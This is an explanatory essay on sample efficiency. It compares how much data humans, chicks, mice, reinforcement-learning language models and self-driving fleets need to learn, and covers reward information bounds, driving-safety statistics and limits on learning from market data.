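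If t is the amount so far and T is the total, an ideal reasoner calculates

P(T | t) ∝ P(T) × 1/T, for T at least as large as t

P(T) is the prior, which Griffiths and Tenenbaum took from public records of life spans, films, poems and so on. The factor 1/T comes from assuming that the observation falls at a random point, so a 100-line poem is half as likely as a 50-line poem to produce a quotation from line 5. The prediction is the median of the resulting distribution.

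Different priors lead to very different prediction rules. Life spans cluster around 75 years, so the best prediction for any young man is about 75. Most films earn little and a few earn enormous amounts, so the best prediction of a film's total earnings is a fixed multiple, about 1.5, of what it has earned so far. Applied to life spans, that rule would predict that a 10-year-old girl will die at 15. For the reigns of pharaohs, the best rule adds a constant of about 6.5 years to the time reigned so far.

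The students' median answers were indistinguishable from the optimal ones for life spans, film lengths, film earnings, poem lengths and terms in the US House of Representatives. They were close for the baking times of cakes, which follow no simple curve, but too high for the reigns of pharaohs. When Griffiths and Tenenbaum asked 35 other students for the length of a typical reign, the median answer was 30 years. Someone who believes that should add about 12.4 years instead of 6.5, which matched the original answers well. Nobody knew the true distribution of times spent on hold with a box office, so Griffiths and Tenenbaum chose the prior that best fitted the answers.

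Marcus and Davis (2013), in *How Robust Are Probabilistic Models of Higher-Level Cognition?*, object that a researcher who can choose the prior after seeing the results can make almost any behaviour look optimal. They also dispute the assumption that people encounter a poem or a film's earnings at a random point. People's favourite lines are mostly the first or last of a poem. Films earn most of their money early, and *The Dark Knight* took $158 million in three days, so nobody would have heard a running total of $10 million. With a more realistic assumption, the best predictions for films would be lower and the students' answers would be too high. Plotting total length also makes the fit look better than it is, because anyone given the fifth line of a poem knows that the poem has at least five. When Marcus and Davis plotted only the lines still to come, the match for poems was noticeably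 looser.

Because of this objection, the fit for time on hold is no evidence of optimality. The objection is weaker for life spans, because the prior came from mortality tables and Griffiths and Tenenbaum adjusted nothing to match the answers. But the near-optimal answers were medians, and a group's median can be more accurate than its members' individual answers. In a reply subtitled *The Wisdom of Individuals or Crowds?*, Mozer and colleagues (2008) showed that the group's accuracy could arise even if each student had recalled only two relevant examples.

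The experiment also does not measure how quickly people acquire such priors, because the students had already had about twenty years to learn how long people live.

The choice of tasks matters as much as the choice of priors. Marcus and Davis describe a study in which a model with correct physics and slight visual noise closely predicted people's judgments about whether towers of blocks would fall. When Marcus and Davis applied the same model to balance beams, which involve the same physics, it predicted that people would always be right. But children and many adults make systematic mistakes, such as counting the weights and ignoring their distance from the pivot.

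A learner can also perform badly because of its prior expectations, even if it updates them perfectly. Herce Castañón, Cardoso-Leite and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal learning under structural environmental uncertainty reveals inherent learning trade-offs*, analysed an ideal learner that sees a sequence of four symbols and predicts the next one. One of six rules determines which symbol usually follows which, and the rule may change without warning. A learner that expects rules to hold nearly always will identify the rule fastest. But if the true rule has many exceptions, this learner mistakes each run of exceptions for a change of rule, so it keeps abandoning the right answer and never learns properly. Some people who look like poor learners in the laboratory may have a prior that works better elsewhere.

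### How much a person can remember and express

Efficiency compares a person with the limit on one task. Two other estimates try to put a total on human learning.

In *How Much Do People Remember?* (1986), the psychologist Thomas Landauer calculated that people must have retained one or two bits per second of studying text or pictures to answer later questions as well as they did. At that rate, after allowing for forgetting, a person would accumulate about 10^9 bits, or 125 megabytes, over the waking hours of a lifetime. His other methods gave similar totals.

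Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (2025), estimated how fast people can turn information into deliberate behaviour. A very fast typist types 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. Shannon estimated that each character of English holds about one bit, so the typist's rate is about 10 bits a second. A champion at solving a Rubik's cube blindfolded needs about 5.5 seconds to memorise it. Specifying one of the cube's 4.3 × 10^19 arrangements takes 65 bits, so the champion's rate is about 12 bits a second. Other feats gave similar results, and Zheng and Meister put the overall rate at about 10 bits a second.

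Someone who kept that up for 16 hours a day over 80 years would get through

10 × 57,600 × 365 × 80 ≈ 1.7 × 10^10 bits

or about 2 gigabytes. This is some 17 times Landauer's figure for what a person retains. Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens, at four bits each, contain about 3,500 times as much.

If the rate is right, the total bounds how much a person could ever type, say or otherwise demonstrate by deliberate choice. It doesn't bound what the senses take in. The retina alone sends millions of bits a second, and the brain could use much of that to tune its vision without any of it appearing in what the person says or does. The total also excludes fine muscle control, such as a violinist's adjustments of pressure and angle, and it doesn't directly determine how many examples a person needs to learn something.

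Landauer's figure has a similar limitation. It measures what people can show they remember, and he thought the brain's physical capacity was probably much larger. He suggested that the spare capacity might explain why human recall is so flexible. So neither estimate shows that a machine with human abilities could fit into 125 megabytes.

### One object in a chick's world

Counting bits or words doesn't show which of them a learner could use. Another approach is to raise an animal and a network in the same surroundings and give them the same test. Chicks suit this well because they can look after themselves from the day they hatch, so researchers can control everything they see.

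Justin Wood hatched 35 chicks in darkness and put each one alone in a chamber with screens on two walls. For a week, the only object in sight was a computer-generated shape that turned back and forth through 60 degrees. Newly hatched chicks become attached to the first object they see and stay near it. In the second week, one screen showed the familiar object, often from an angle the chick had never seen, and the other showed a new object. The chicks spent more time beside the familiar object, even when the new object's image was more similar to what they had seen in the first week.

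Pandey, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks*, built a copy of the chamber in a video-game engine. They moved a virtual chick around it, recorded 10,000 images from its point of view, and trained networks on these images alone, without labels. Five training methods gave scores between 68.5% and 82.6% on recognising the object from new angles, where guessing gives 50%. The best network, a small one, later reached 88.9%, and its gains levelled off at around 20,000 images.

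The networks that produced these scores apply the same small filters across the whole picture, a design that suits images. Transformers lack this advantage, and researchers generally think they need a lot of data. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, trained some on 80,000 images from the virtual chamber. The training rewarded a network for producing similar representations of images less than a third of a second apart, which usually show the same thing from slightly different angles. All of the transformers matched or beat the chicks, although the smallest did worse than the others.

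The networks' 80,000 images amount to a little over two hours of viewing at ten images a second. The paper estimates that a newborn animal's brain learns from about 430,000 images in its first day, or 3 million in the week before the test. The networks saw about a fortieth as many different images as the chicks. But they went through theirs 100 times, so counted by presentations they had 8 million, more than twice as much training as the chicks. Nobody knows how often a chick's brain replays what it has seen, and there is no agreed way to count images for an animal.

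Matching the learners' surroundings gives better evidence than comparing totals, because a ratio of 150,000 to 1 between two word counts can't show whether the gap comes from the information available or from the learner. A chick that has seen only one object can't have learned about objects from anything else, and the network's images come from the same surroundings. If the network succeeds, those surroundings contained enough information for a learner without inborn knowledge of objects. If it fails where the chick succeeds, the cause must be a difference between the learners, either in their priors or in how they gathered their data.

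The match between the chicks and the networks was far from perfect, however. To get an answer out of a network, the researchers trained a simple classifier on its output, usually with labelled images from 11 of the 12 ranges of angles, and tested it on the twelfth. The chicks received no labels. With this help, even untrained image-friendly networks scored 60 to 76%. Scores stayed well above chance when the classifier saw labels for only one range of angles, which is closer to the chicks' situation. The networks also received a fixed set of images, whereas a chick decides where to look.

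Garimella, Pak and colleagues (2024), in *A Newborn Embodied Turing Test for Comparing Object Segmentation*, removed both differences and got the opposite result. Their real chicks spent five days in a chamber where one object rotated in front of one background picture. Virtual chicks, each controlled by a network, spent a million steps in a copy of that chamber. They chose their own movements and were rewarded for keeping the object large in their field of view, and all of them learned to approach it. In the test, the object appeared on other backgrounds. All the real chicks still recognised it, but none of the virtual ones did, because they had learned the object and its background as a single thing.

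Since the object and the background always appeared together, a learner that relies only on which features occur together has no reason to separate them. One clue was that the object turned and the background didn't. Real chicks depend heavily on such movement, and Pandey, Lee and colleagues report that chicks fail to form a stable idea of an object that moves too fast or too jerkily. *The Development of Object Recognition Requires Experience with the Surface Features* also found that chicks recognised solid-looking objects but not line drawings of the same objects. Chicks seem to have a prior that suits real objects in motion, which would explain why they learn so much from a single object.

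Part of that prior may come from training. Before birth or hatching, waves of spontaneous activity sweep across the retina and help to organise the visual system. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, simulated these waves with settings measured in chicks and trained small transformers on up to 160,000 images of them. Although the networks had seen no objects or scenes, their early layers became sensitive to the orientation of lines and their later layers to shape, and later layers responded to larger areas of the image. Newborn visual systems have all three features, and the untrained transformers had none.

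The authors conclude that brains and transformers learn in common ways. That goes further than the evidence, because different procedures can produce similar results, and the authors cite much simpler methods that also learn to detect edges from simulated waves. The experiment does show that the networks in the earlier comparisons lacked some training that every chick has had. It also suggests how a small genome could supply a useful prior. The genome needs to specify only a process that generates practice data, and the developing brain can learn the rest from that data.

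### Mice in a labyrinth

Laboratory mice have a reputation as slow learners. In a typical experiment, a mouse sees a striped pattern on the left or right and has to turn a wheel the correct way to get a drink. Mice usually need thousands of trials over weeks to learn this one-bit choice.

Matthew Rosenberg, Tony Zhang, Pietro Perona and Markus Meister gave mice a more natural problem in *Mice in a labyrinth show rapid learning, sudden insight, and efficient exploration* (2021). They connected a cage to a dark maze that forked six times in a row, giving it 63 junctions and 64 dead ends, one of which supplied water. The mice could enter and leave the maze freely for a night. At each junction on the way in, a mouse could go left, go right or turn back, so a direct run to the water was one of 3^6 = 729 sequences of choices, and specifying it takes close to 10 bits.

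Thirsty mice were making such runs after about ten drinks. Rosenberg and colleagues calculate that this is about 1,000 times faster than mice learn in the standard experiments. Many of the mice improved abruptly, from one minute to the next. The mice needed even less practice to find the way out, and could run straight home from deep inside the maze on their first try.

An ideal learner that remembered every turn and knew that the water never moved would need to find the water only once. Measured in rewards, mice come within about a factor of ten of that limit in the maze, but they are far from the limit in the wheel task. They use the same brain for both tasks, but mice have lived in burrows for millions of years and probably start with good assumptions about tunnels and none that connect stripes, wheels and water.

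Some of the thousandfold difference comes from counting only rewards. A mouse in the labyrinth made about 2,000 decisions an hour, and it saw a little more of the layout at each turn, whether or not it found water. By its tenth drink it could have made a thousand or more decisions. The difference between the maze and the wheel is therefore much smaller when measured in actions than in drinks.

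## One verdict per attempt: the information in a reward

A mouse in the labyrinth made a hundred or more decisions for each drink. A language model that is learning to reason may write tens of thousands of tokens for each reward. In the usual form of reinforcement learning for such models, the model works through a problem and gives an answer, and a program marks the answer right or wrong. If the model succeeds with probability p, the mark provides on average at most

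H(p) = p log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) log₂(1/(1 − p))

bits. This is Shannon's entropy for two outcomes, and it comes to 1 bit at p = 0.5, 0.47 bits at p = 0.1 and about 0.011 bits at p = 0.001. The length of the attempt doesn't appear in the formula, so a mark on a million tokens of reasoning can provide no more than a mark on a one-word answer.

A weak model would learn far more from seeing the answer than from having its attempt marked right or wrong. If a problem has one right answer and the model gives it a probability of 0.001, reading the answer provides log₂(1,000), or about 10 bits. Marks would take almost 900 attempts to provide as much. At p = 0.5, the answer and the mark provide one bit each. Marks also become uninformative when the model nearly always succeeds, which is a problem when trying to raise its reliability from 99% to 99.9%.

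### Counting the bits

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, set out the argument in *LoRA Without Regret*, a September 2025 post from the AI company Thinking Machines. The argument concerns policy-gradient methods, which developers use for most reasoning models. These methods calculate which change to the parameters would make an attempt more likely, then multiply that change by a number based on the reward. Calculating the change doesn't require a grader, so any information in the update about what the grader rewards must come from that one number.

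Schulman's training run used about 10,000 mathematics problems with 32 attempts at each, so it could absorb at most 320,000 bits. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1-Zero on 5.3 million attempts, which provided at most 5.3 million bits, or about 0.7 megabytes. A small set of adjustable parameters should be enough to store so little information. Schulman froze an 8-billion-parameter model, attached about 3 million extra parameters and trained only those. The model learned as well as it did when all its parameters were trained.

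In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), published by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, the philosopher Toby Ord compares the information a model gets from reinforcement learning with what it gets from pretraining. Late in pretraining, each token still provides about 3 bits of information that the model did not predict, so 10,000 tokens provide about 30,000 bits. A reasoning attempt of the same length provides at most one bit, a ratio of 30,000 to 1. The ratio grows in proportion to the length of the attempt, reaching 3 million to 1 for a task that takes a million tokens.

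The figure of 3 bits overstates what a model learns from each token in pretraining, because most of that surprise is noise. Under the corrected Chinchilla law, no training could remove about 2.6 of Chinchilla's 2.8 bits per token. As a check, Ord divides the storage in GPT-4's parameters by its number of training tokens and again gets about 3 bits per token, but he assumes about 30 bits per parameter. Experiments that Thinking Machines cites found a capacity of about 2 bits per parameter, which would give 0.2 bits per token. Either correction shrinks the gap by a factor of ten or fifteen, to at least 2,000 to 1.

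*Empirically Validating the Information-Theoretic Gap Between SL and RL* tested the theory directly on a small scale, using 60 training runs in which a model had to memorise a random number. As predicted, the model learned much faster when it was shown the number than when its guesses were marked.

### Why a success rate near the middle teaches most

Most developers now use a method called GRPO or a close variant. The model makes several attempts at the same problem, and the method subtracts the group's average reward from each attempt's reward. If two attempts out of eight are right, the average is 0.25, so each right attempt gets +0.75 and each wrong one gets −0.25. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every difference is zero and the model learns nothing from that group.

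*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) gives the chance of such a wasted group as p^G + (1 − p)^G, where p is the success rate and G is the number of attempts. For groups of eight, that is under 1% at p = 0.5, 43% at p = 0.1 and 99% at p = 0.001. *DRIFT* (2026) therefore concentrates training on problems with success rates from 0.2 to 0.8, where at least 83.2% of groups contain both right and wrong attempts.

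Mixed groups also differ in how much a model can learn from them. Four right answers out of eight allow 16 comparisons between a right attempt and a wrong one, while one right answer allows only seven. The variance of the reward, p(1 − p), also peaks at a success rate of one half. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) cites experiments that find the best success rate near 50%, but notes that neither the number of comparisons nor the variance proves this. The peak can be fairly flat. The standard version of GRPO divides by the spread of rewards in the group, and according to *Restoring the Sweet Spot* (2026) this makes the strength of the update proportional to √(p(1 − p)). A problem with a 10% success rate then provides 60% of the maximum, instead of the 36% that p(1 − p) would give.

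Larger groups help with hard problems, but they require more attempts per problem. By a formula in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO*, getting within 10% of a very large group's signal takes five attempts at p = 0.5 and about 126 at p = 0.01. *Max Out GRPO Signal* instead makes hard problems easier, the same approach that worked for long chains of parities. It shows the model the beginning of a solution and adjusts the length of that beginning to keep the success rate near its target.

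### Few bits, but useful ones

If rewards carry so little information, it is puzzling that they work so well. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a blog post by a researcher who at first accepted Ord's reasoning, reports that reinforcement learning often produces strong gains in as few as ten training steps. At R1-Zero's batch size, ten steps would provide about 5,000 bits.

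The post's explanation is that bits differ in value. Pretraining rewards a model for predicting every word, including many that have nothing to do with solving the task. A mark contains at most one bit, but that bit is about success. Ord similarly concedes that some of what pretraining teaches is of little use, such as the exact wording of a hasty comment on a discussion board. Pretraining also already gives a model most of what it needs, so it may take few bits to turn an occasional success into a regular one.

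In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) trained a model of 7.6 billion parameters with reinforcement learning, but adjusted only 13 numbers of 16 bits each, or 208 bits in total. The model's average score on six mathematics tests rose from 40.3% to 50.1%. Training all the parameters brought it to 55.2%, so 208 bits were enough to store about two-thirds of the improvement. Training the same 13 numbers on worked solutions to easier problems produced about half the gain that rewards did, perhaps because a model that imitates a solution has to store its wording along with the method.

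The model family may have seen similar problems in pretraining, and another family needed more parameters. Still, the entropy bound was far from being what limited the training, even for this one skill. There were 208 bits to fill, so by that bound alone, 208 attempts might have been enough. The run on the harder problems made about 205,000, nearly a thousand times as many.

The limited information in a reward matters more for skills that are far from anything the model can do. *How Can LLM RL Work* agrees with Patel, who made a version of the bits argument in 2025, that pretraining first has to bring the success rate up to a reasonable level. Nobody could teach a network English from scratch by marking its essays right or wrong. Between pretraining and reinforcement learning, developers train models on text that resembles the target task, which raises the success rate and leaves less to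 learn from rewards.

Ord suspects that because rewards provide so few bits, models learn narrowly from them. Pretraining taught models thousands of subjects that nobody had chosen, whereas rewards mainly improve the skills developers train for. Consistent with this, leading developers commonly train a separate expert for each field and then merge the experts into one model, according to *Replay, Don't Resample* (2026).

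### A grade with an explanation

Schulman's bound applies only to methods that learn from one number per attempt. Marking every step can provide more information. If a solution has 20 steps and the first error is equally likely to be in any of them, learning its location provides 4.3 bits. Ord points out that partial credit also raises the limit, since a reward stored as a 32-bit number could in theory hold 32 bits, but doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits.

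Written feedback can carry much more information than a single verdict. A student who gets an essay or a proof back with comments learns what was wrong as well as whether it was wrong. Computer programs often produce such comments automatically. Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, give the example of an error message that reports a division by zero in line 73 and the input that caused it.

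Their method gives this message to the model that wrote the faulty program, and the model uses it to recompute the probability of each token in its attempt. Tokens that led to the error become less likely, and others hardly change. Training then pushes the model towards assigning these new probabilities without the message.

On competitive programming problems, the method reached 48.8% accuracy, compared with 41.2% for an improved version of GRPO. It matched GRPO's final accuracy with a quarter of the attempts. On very hard problems, where the model had less than a 3% chance of success in 64 tries, it found solutions with a third as many attempts as repeated trying. The model can learn from an error message after its first failure, but with GRPO it can't start learning such a problem until an attempt succeeds. Even in tasks marked only right or wrong, using a successful attempt as feedback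 for failed ones raised average accuracy from 66.6% to 70.2%.

These savings are much smaller than the difference in raw bits between a mark and a paragraph. One reason is that the learner has to understand the comment. *Learning from Language Feedback via Variational Policy Distillation* (2026) notes that the benefit of methods like this one depends entirely on how well the model can already interpret feedback, and proposes training that ability too. Hübotter and colleagues found larger gains with larger models. *Reinforcement Learning from Rich Feedback with Distributional DAgger* (2026) proves that moving a model towards a version of itself that has hindsight can also make the model worse, even if the version with hindsight gets more reward on average.

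People also depend on background knowledge, since a comment about dividing by zero doesn't help a child who hasn't learned division. But a student may need only one or two tries at a problem. If a model needs hundreds or thousands of attempts, as Patel reports, a fourfold saving still leaves dozens at best. Within a session, a model can often use a comment immediately, as a person can. *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (2026) starts from the observation that a critique often turns a wrong first answer into a correct second one. The model needs the additional attempts to make the lesson permanent.

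### Getting more from each mark

Other methods leave the mark as it is and try to learn more from it. According to the survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026), most training uses each attempt for a few updates and then discards it. The Atari programs stored their attempts and reused them, but learning from old attempts can destabilise a language model, because after some updates the model would no longer write what it wrote earlier.

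Recent experiments have had more success by limiting how old the attempts can be. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, Yoo, Park and colleagues (2026) keep all the new attempts in each batch and add stored ones whose reward differed most from their group's average. This method beat GRPO at three model sizes on five mathematics tests. *Efficient RL Training for LLMs with Experience Replay* also found that reuse can greatly reduce the computation used to generate attempts without making the final model worse. *ReFlow* (2026) warns that reuse doesn't necessarily improve the whole training process, because it also changes how the work has to be divided among machines.

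Another option is to apply a learned value estimate, like EfficientZero V2's, to half-finished attempts, so that training can reward the step that improved the odds of success. The estimate is learned from earlier verdicts, so it adds no new ones, but it can spread their information over many steps. *How Can LLM RL Work* reports that value estimates and replay have both done worse than plain group methods for language models, though the newer results qualify that finding for replay.

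### Discovery costs more than copying

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel describes reinforcement learning as using computation and a checker to find good data, then training on those data. An experiment from November 2026 supports this description. In *Reinforcement Learning Can Be Recovered From Its Own Rollouts*, Sheng, Gu and colleagues (2026) saved every attempt from a run of 1,000 training steps. They then trained a copy of the starting model to imitate those attempts in their original order. They included both right and wrong answers and gave the copy no marks.

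On four tests, the copy's scores stayed within about one percentage point of the original's on average throughout training. The last batch alone, 0.1% of the attempts, was nearly enough to reproduce the final result. On logic puzzles about truth-tellers and liars, the starting model scored 71.9 points below the trained original, while a copy trained repeatedly on only the last batch scored 0.9 points below it. A smaller model on another task needed the last 50 batches. When Sheng and colleagues replayed the attempts in reverse, the copy's score on a mathematics test rose from 57% to 70% within 100 steps, then fell back to 57% as it reached the early, poor attempts.

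This result is consistent with the limit on marks, because the model that wrote the last batch had already been trained on about a thousand batches of verdicts, which influenced every token it wrote. But the result weakens one part of the argument in *How Can LLM RL Work*, the claim that imitation fails because irrelevant detail obscures the signal. Imitation worked well here once there was an improved model to imitate.

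A teacher model can also grade every token of the student's own attempts. Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation* compares ordinary reinforcement learning to playing chess and hearing only who won, and on-policy distillation to having a coach grade each move. A model trained with 70 steps of reinforcement learning served as the teacher, and a student starting from the same initial model caught up in fewer than ten steps, using 50 to 100 times less computation.

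That figure excludes the computation used to train the teacher. *Unpacking the Compute Efficiency of Strong-to-Weak OPD against GRPO* (2026) found a similar 50-fold saving but argues that the teacher's training must be counted, which removes the advantage if the teacher passes on only one skill to one student. The method has a clearer advantage when it merges several experts. Merging two added 5.2% to the computation used to train them, and merging four added 8.0%. The teacher also has to resemble the student. In *MOPD* (2026), replacing a mathematics teacher with a larger model from a different training run made training unstable.

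So the low rate of information from marks applies mainly to the first model to discover a skill. Later models can learn the skill from that model's text, with thousands of tokens to learn from in each attempt. People do something similar when they teach a result that took years to find, though a teacher can't grade every word a student thinks.

### Bits per attempt and bits per day

A limit on bits per attempt holds back learning in calendar time only if attempts are slow or few. *Reinforcement Learning, Bit by Bit* (2021) observes that the bottleneck is usually computation in a simulation but often data in a real environment. Ten thousand one-hour attempts run in parallel can provide up to 10,000 bits an hour, and adding machines raises the total.

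Mathematics comes close to the ideal case, because a computer can check a formal proof without waiting for a real-world result. OpenAI's faster multiplication method from October 2026 suggests that AI can reach the frontier of such a field even with sparse rewards, though it doesn't show how much of the model's ability came from marks. The feedback can also include more than a mark. Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof, reports where a proof fails.

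Running attempts in parallel doesn't remove all the waiting, because each training step starts from the model the previous step produced. The 70 steps in Thinking Machines' experiment would take about three days if every attempt lasted an hour, and almost six years if every attempt were a month-long project. Each month-long step would also need a batch of projects running side by side and somebody to judge them. For work like that, a developer would have to find feedback that arrives before the project ends.

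## Driving and experiments: when the world returns data slowly

*The data black hole at the center of AI* estimates that a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. At 25 miles an hour, that is 500 miles. The driverless-taxi company Waymo reports that its cars had covered 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel by June 2026. By late November, Tesla owners had driven 18 billion miles using the company's Full Self-Driving software, including 7.17 billion in cities, according to the Hindi newspaper Amar Ujala's *टेस्ला एफएसडी की बड़ी छलांग*. Waymo's total is about 540,000 times the teenager's practice, and Tesla's is about 36 million times.

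Neither ratio measures sample efficiency well. Waymo's total leaves out test drives with a person at the wheel. Tesla's total combines miles from several years and software versions, and doesn't show how much of that driving engineers used for training. The cars and the human learners also reach different levels of skill. Waymo's cars have 82% fewer injury crashes than the average human driver in the same areas, while new teenage drivers crash more often than average.

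Patel puts the gap at a factor of 1,000 to 10,000, even counting everything the teenager has experienced since birth. Sixteen years contain about 90,000 waking hours. At 25 miles an hour, Tesla's total comes to 720 million hours, or 8,000 times as many, which fits Patel's range. Waymo's driverless miles come to 11 million hours, only about 120 times as many.

### Why a teenager needs so little practice

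The usual explanation is that a 16-year-old already knows most of what driving requires. Someone who has spent years walking along streets and riding in cars can recognise a cyclist and expects a child to run after a ball. The same kind of knowledge helped people in Dubey and colleagues' platform game.

Byrnes agrees that the comparison is unfair but thinks the explanation leaves something out. If prior experience were all that mattered, engineers could train a general learning algorithm on the equivalent of 18 years of virtual worlds, videos and books, then teach it to drive with 30 hours of lessons. That would be far easier than what Waymo and Tesla have done. Since nobody has managed it, Byrnes concludes that no known algorithm can learn this way.

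The computer in the car may also be too small. It has to react within a fraction of a second, so designers can't use a very large network, and smaller networks generally need more data to reach the same performance. One participant in the debate with Byrnes gave 60% odds that a much larger relative of EfficientZero V2 could learn to drive as well as a person from about two years of varied driving, though that model would need more than a thousand times the memory of Tesla's current onboard computer. But two years is far more than 30 hours, and the same participant accepted that some algorithmic ideas are missing. To separate the two explanations, researchers could give a model too large for any car the same 30 hours of lessons and test it in a realistic simulator.

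### Many cars at once

Inefficient learning can still be fast in calendar time, because a fleet can collect data in parallel. Teslarati's *Tesla FSD (Supervised) fleet passes 8.4 billion cumulative miles* (2026) reports that annual miles driven with Tesla's software rose from about 6 million in 2021 to 4.25 billion in 2025. By November 2026 the fleet was adding a billion miles in little more than three weeks. One car driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 4,600 years to drive a billion miles. If a learner needed a million times the teenager's 500 miles, Tesla's fleet could collect them in under two weeks.

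But driving many miles doesn't guarantee success. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, estimated that safe unsupervised driving would take roughly 10 billion miles of training data. Tesla's fleet passed that total during 2026, yet the company still tells owners to watch the road and be ready to take over. Its driverless taxis have covered far less. On 24 November, the company's count of miles driven without a safety monitor in the car passed 6 million. Tesla announced 10 million robotaxi miles on 2 December, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that this may include supervised driving. Either Musk's estimate was too low or something other than mileage is limiting the system.

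### How many miles it takes to show that a car is safe

Showing that a car rarely kills anyone requires a minimum number of miles of driving, however well the car has learned to drive. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, calculated that minimum using the 2013 US death rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles as a benchmark.

If a fleet causes F deaths per mile, its chance of driving n miles without a death is (1 − F)^n, which is very close to e^(−Fn). Suppose the fleet is exactly as deadly as the benchmark. For a clean record to show with 95% confidence that the rate is lower, such a fleet must have at most a 5% chance of producing that record:

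e^(−Fn) ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ −ln(0.05) / F = 3.0 / (1.09 × 10⁻⁸) ≈ 275 million miles

This is the PAC formula from learning theory, applied to a single candidate rule. With fewer miles, a record without deaths could too easily be due to luck. After 100 million miles, for example, a fleet as deadly as human drivers would still have a one-in-three chance of having caused no deaths.

Kalra and Paddock calculated that 100 cars driving around the clock at 25 miles an hour would take 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles. By June 2026, Waymo was driving more than 4 million miles a week, according to *Waymo achieves 94% fewer serious-injury crashes than humans over 220 million miles* (Alvarez, 2026). At that rate, covering the same distance would take about 16 months.

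The figure is a best case, because even a fleet with half the human death rate has only a 22% chance of driving that far without a death. Kalra and Paddock also calculated that estimating a death rate similar to the human one to within 20% requires about 96 deaths, which means 8.8 billion miles of driving. Showing that a fleet is 20% safer than people, with an 80% chance that the test succeeds, takes 11 billion miles. The same test for a 5% improvement takes 215 billion miles.

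Large improvements are easier to demonstrate. If a fleet's death rate were 80% below the benchmark, the fleet would have an 87% chance of passing a test that allowed up to two deaths in about 580 million miles. Passing would give 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate is below the benchmark.

An examiner can license a teenager who has driven far less than 275 million miles because millions of other people have passed similar tests and their death rate is known. That record gives the examiner a strong prior, but no such record exists for a new kind of driver.

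### Injuries and simulated crashes

More frequent events provide evidence sooner. For injuries, Kalra and Paddock put the minimum at 3.9 million miles, because people reported 77 injuries per 100 million miles. Waymo says it hasn't driven enough to reach a statistically significant conclusion about deaths, so it combines them with serious injuries. By its figures, its cars had about 3 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone, and average human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance in the same areas. Its cars had about 180 crashes with any injury, compared with about 1,020 for human drivers.

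These gaps are much too large to be due to chance. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it used crash reports that companies must file with the US road-safety regulator, and it adjusted for where in each city the cars drive. It also adjusted the any-injury comparison, but not the others, for the roughly one-third of human injury crashes that are never reported to the police. The data exclude motorways, and the cities involved get little snow.

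To infer a low death rate from a low injury rate, we have to assume that the share of crashes that are fatal is similar for Waymo's cars and human drivers. This seems reasonable, since Waymo's cars don't speed and aren't driven by drunk or distracted people. But a software fault that caused very few crashes, nearly all of them deadly, could go unnoticed in the injury figures. Waymo also pools the miles driven by all its software versions, because each version alone has too few miles for a comparison. Much of the data therefore comes from older software than the cars use now.

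Simulation lets developers test rare situations without waiting for them to occur. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

But a simulator can only test situations its designers have thought of or recorded, with other road users behaving as the designers assume. Reconstructing human crashes won't reveal a mistake that only a machine would make. Engineers need real driving to find out how often each situation comes up and whether they have missed any. Kalra and Paddock recommend simulation, along with pilot programmes and rules that regulators revise as evidence comes in, and they expect some uncertainty to remain when the cars go on sale.

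### Markets have only one history

A company can collect more miles by adding cars, but it can't run markets in parallel to collect more months of stock-market history. Chen, Kelly and Malamud (2025), in *Limits To (Machine) Learning*, worked out how much predictability can go undetected in a short, noisy record.

They treat each month's return as a predictable part plus random noise. The methods they study predict the next return with a weighted sum of past returns, where the weights depend on signals such as interest rates and share valuations. Because every past return contains noise, so does the prediction. Let L be the sum of the squared weights, averaged over many predictions. The inherited noise then adds at least L times the variance of the original noise to the average squared error. It follows that

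true R² ≥ (achieved R² + L) / (1 + L)

R² is the share of the variation in returns that a prediction accounts for. A plain average of the last 100 months gives each month a weight of 0.01, so L is 0.01. L can become large when a method uses more signals than there are months of data. If L is 0.25 and a method achieves an R² of zero, the true R² must be at least 20%.

Chen and colleagues' predictions for the US stock market had a negative R², meaning they were worse than always predicting zero. Yet by their formula at least 20% of the variation is predictable in principle, while the best machine-learning models predict 1 to 2% of the variation in monthly returns. The 20% figure depends on the noise having the same distribution every month, which is doubtful because the market swings much more in a crisis than in a quiet year.

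The bound applies only to learners whose predictions are weighted sums of past outcomes, though Chen and colleagues extend it to neural networks by treating a trained network as approximately such a sum. A learner with a better prior might therefore find more of the pattern. For changes in the Treasury bill rate that its previous value doesn't predict, the formula implied that at least 10% of the variation was predictable, and a more flexible model that selected its own signals predicted 10%. But if the available methods have already extracted what they can from a century of monthly data, doubling the data will take another century.

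### Choosing the next experiment

Researchers can choose what data to collect, so choosing experiments well can partly make up for slow feedback. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well AI models choose experiments, using eight open-ended AI research problems on subjects such as selecting pretraining data and modelling human preferences. The model under test described each experiment in words. A separate AI programmer, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code, ran it and reported the result, so that differences in programming skill would matter less. Experiments ran one at a time on a single high-end chip, for at most 40 hours of computing and 120 hours of elapsed time.

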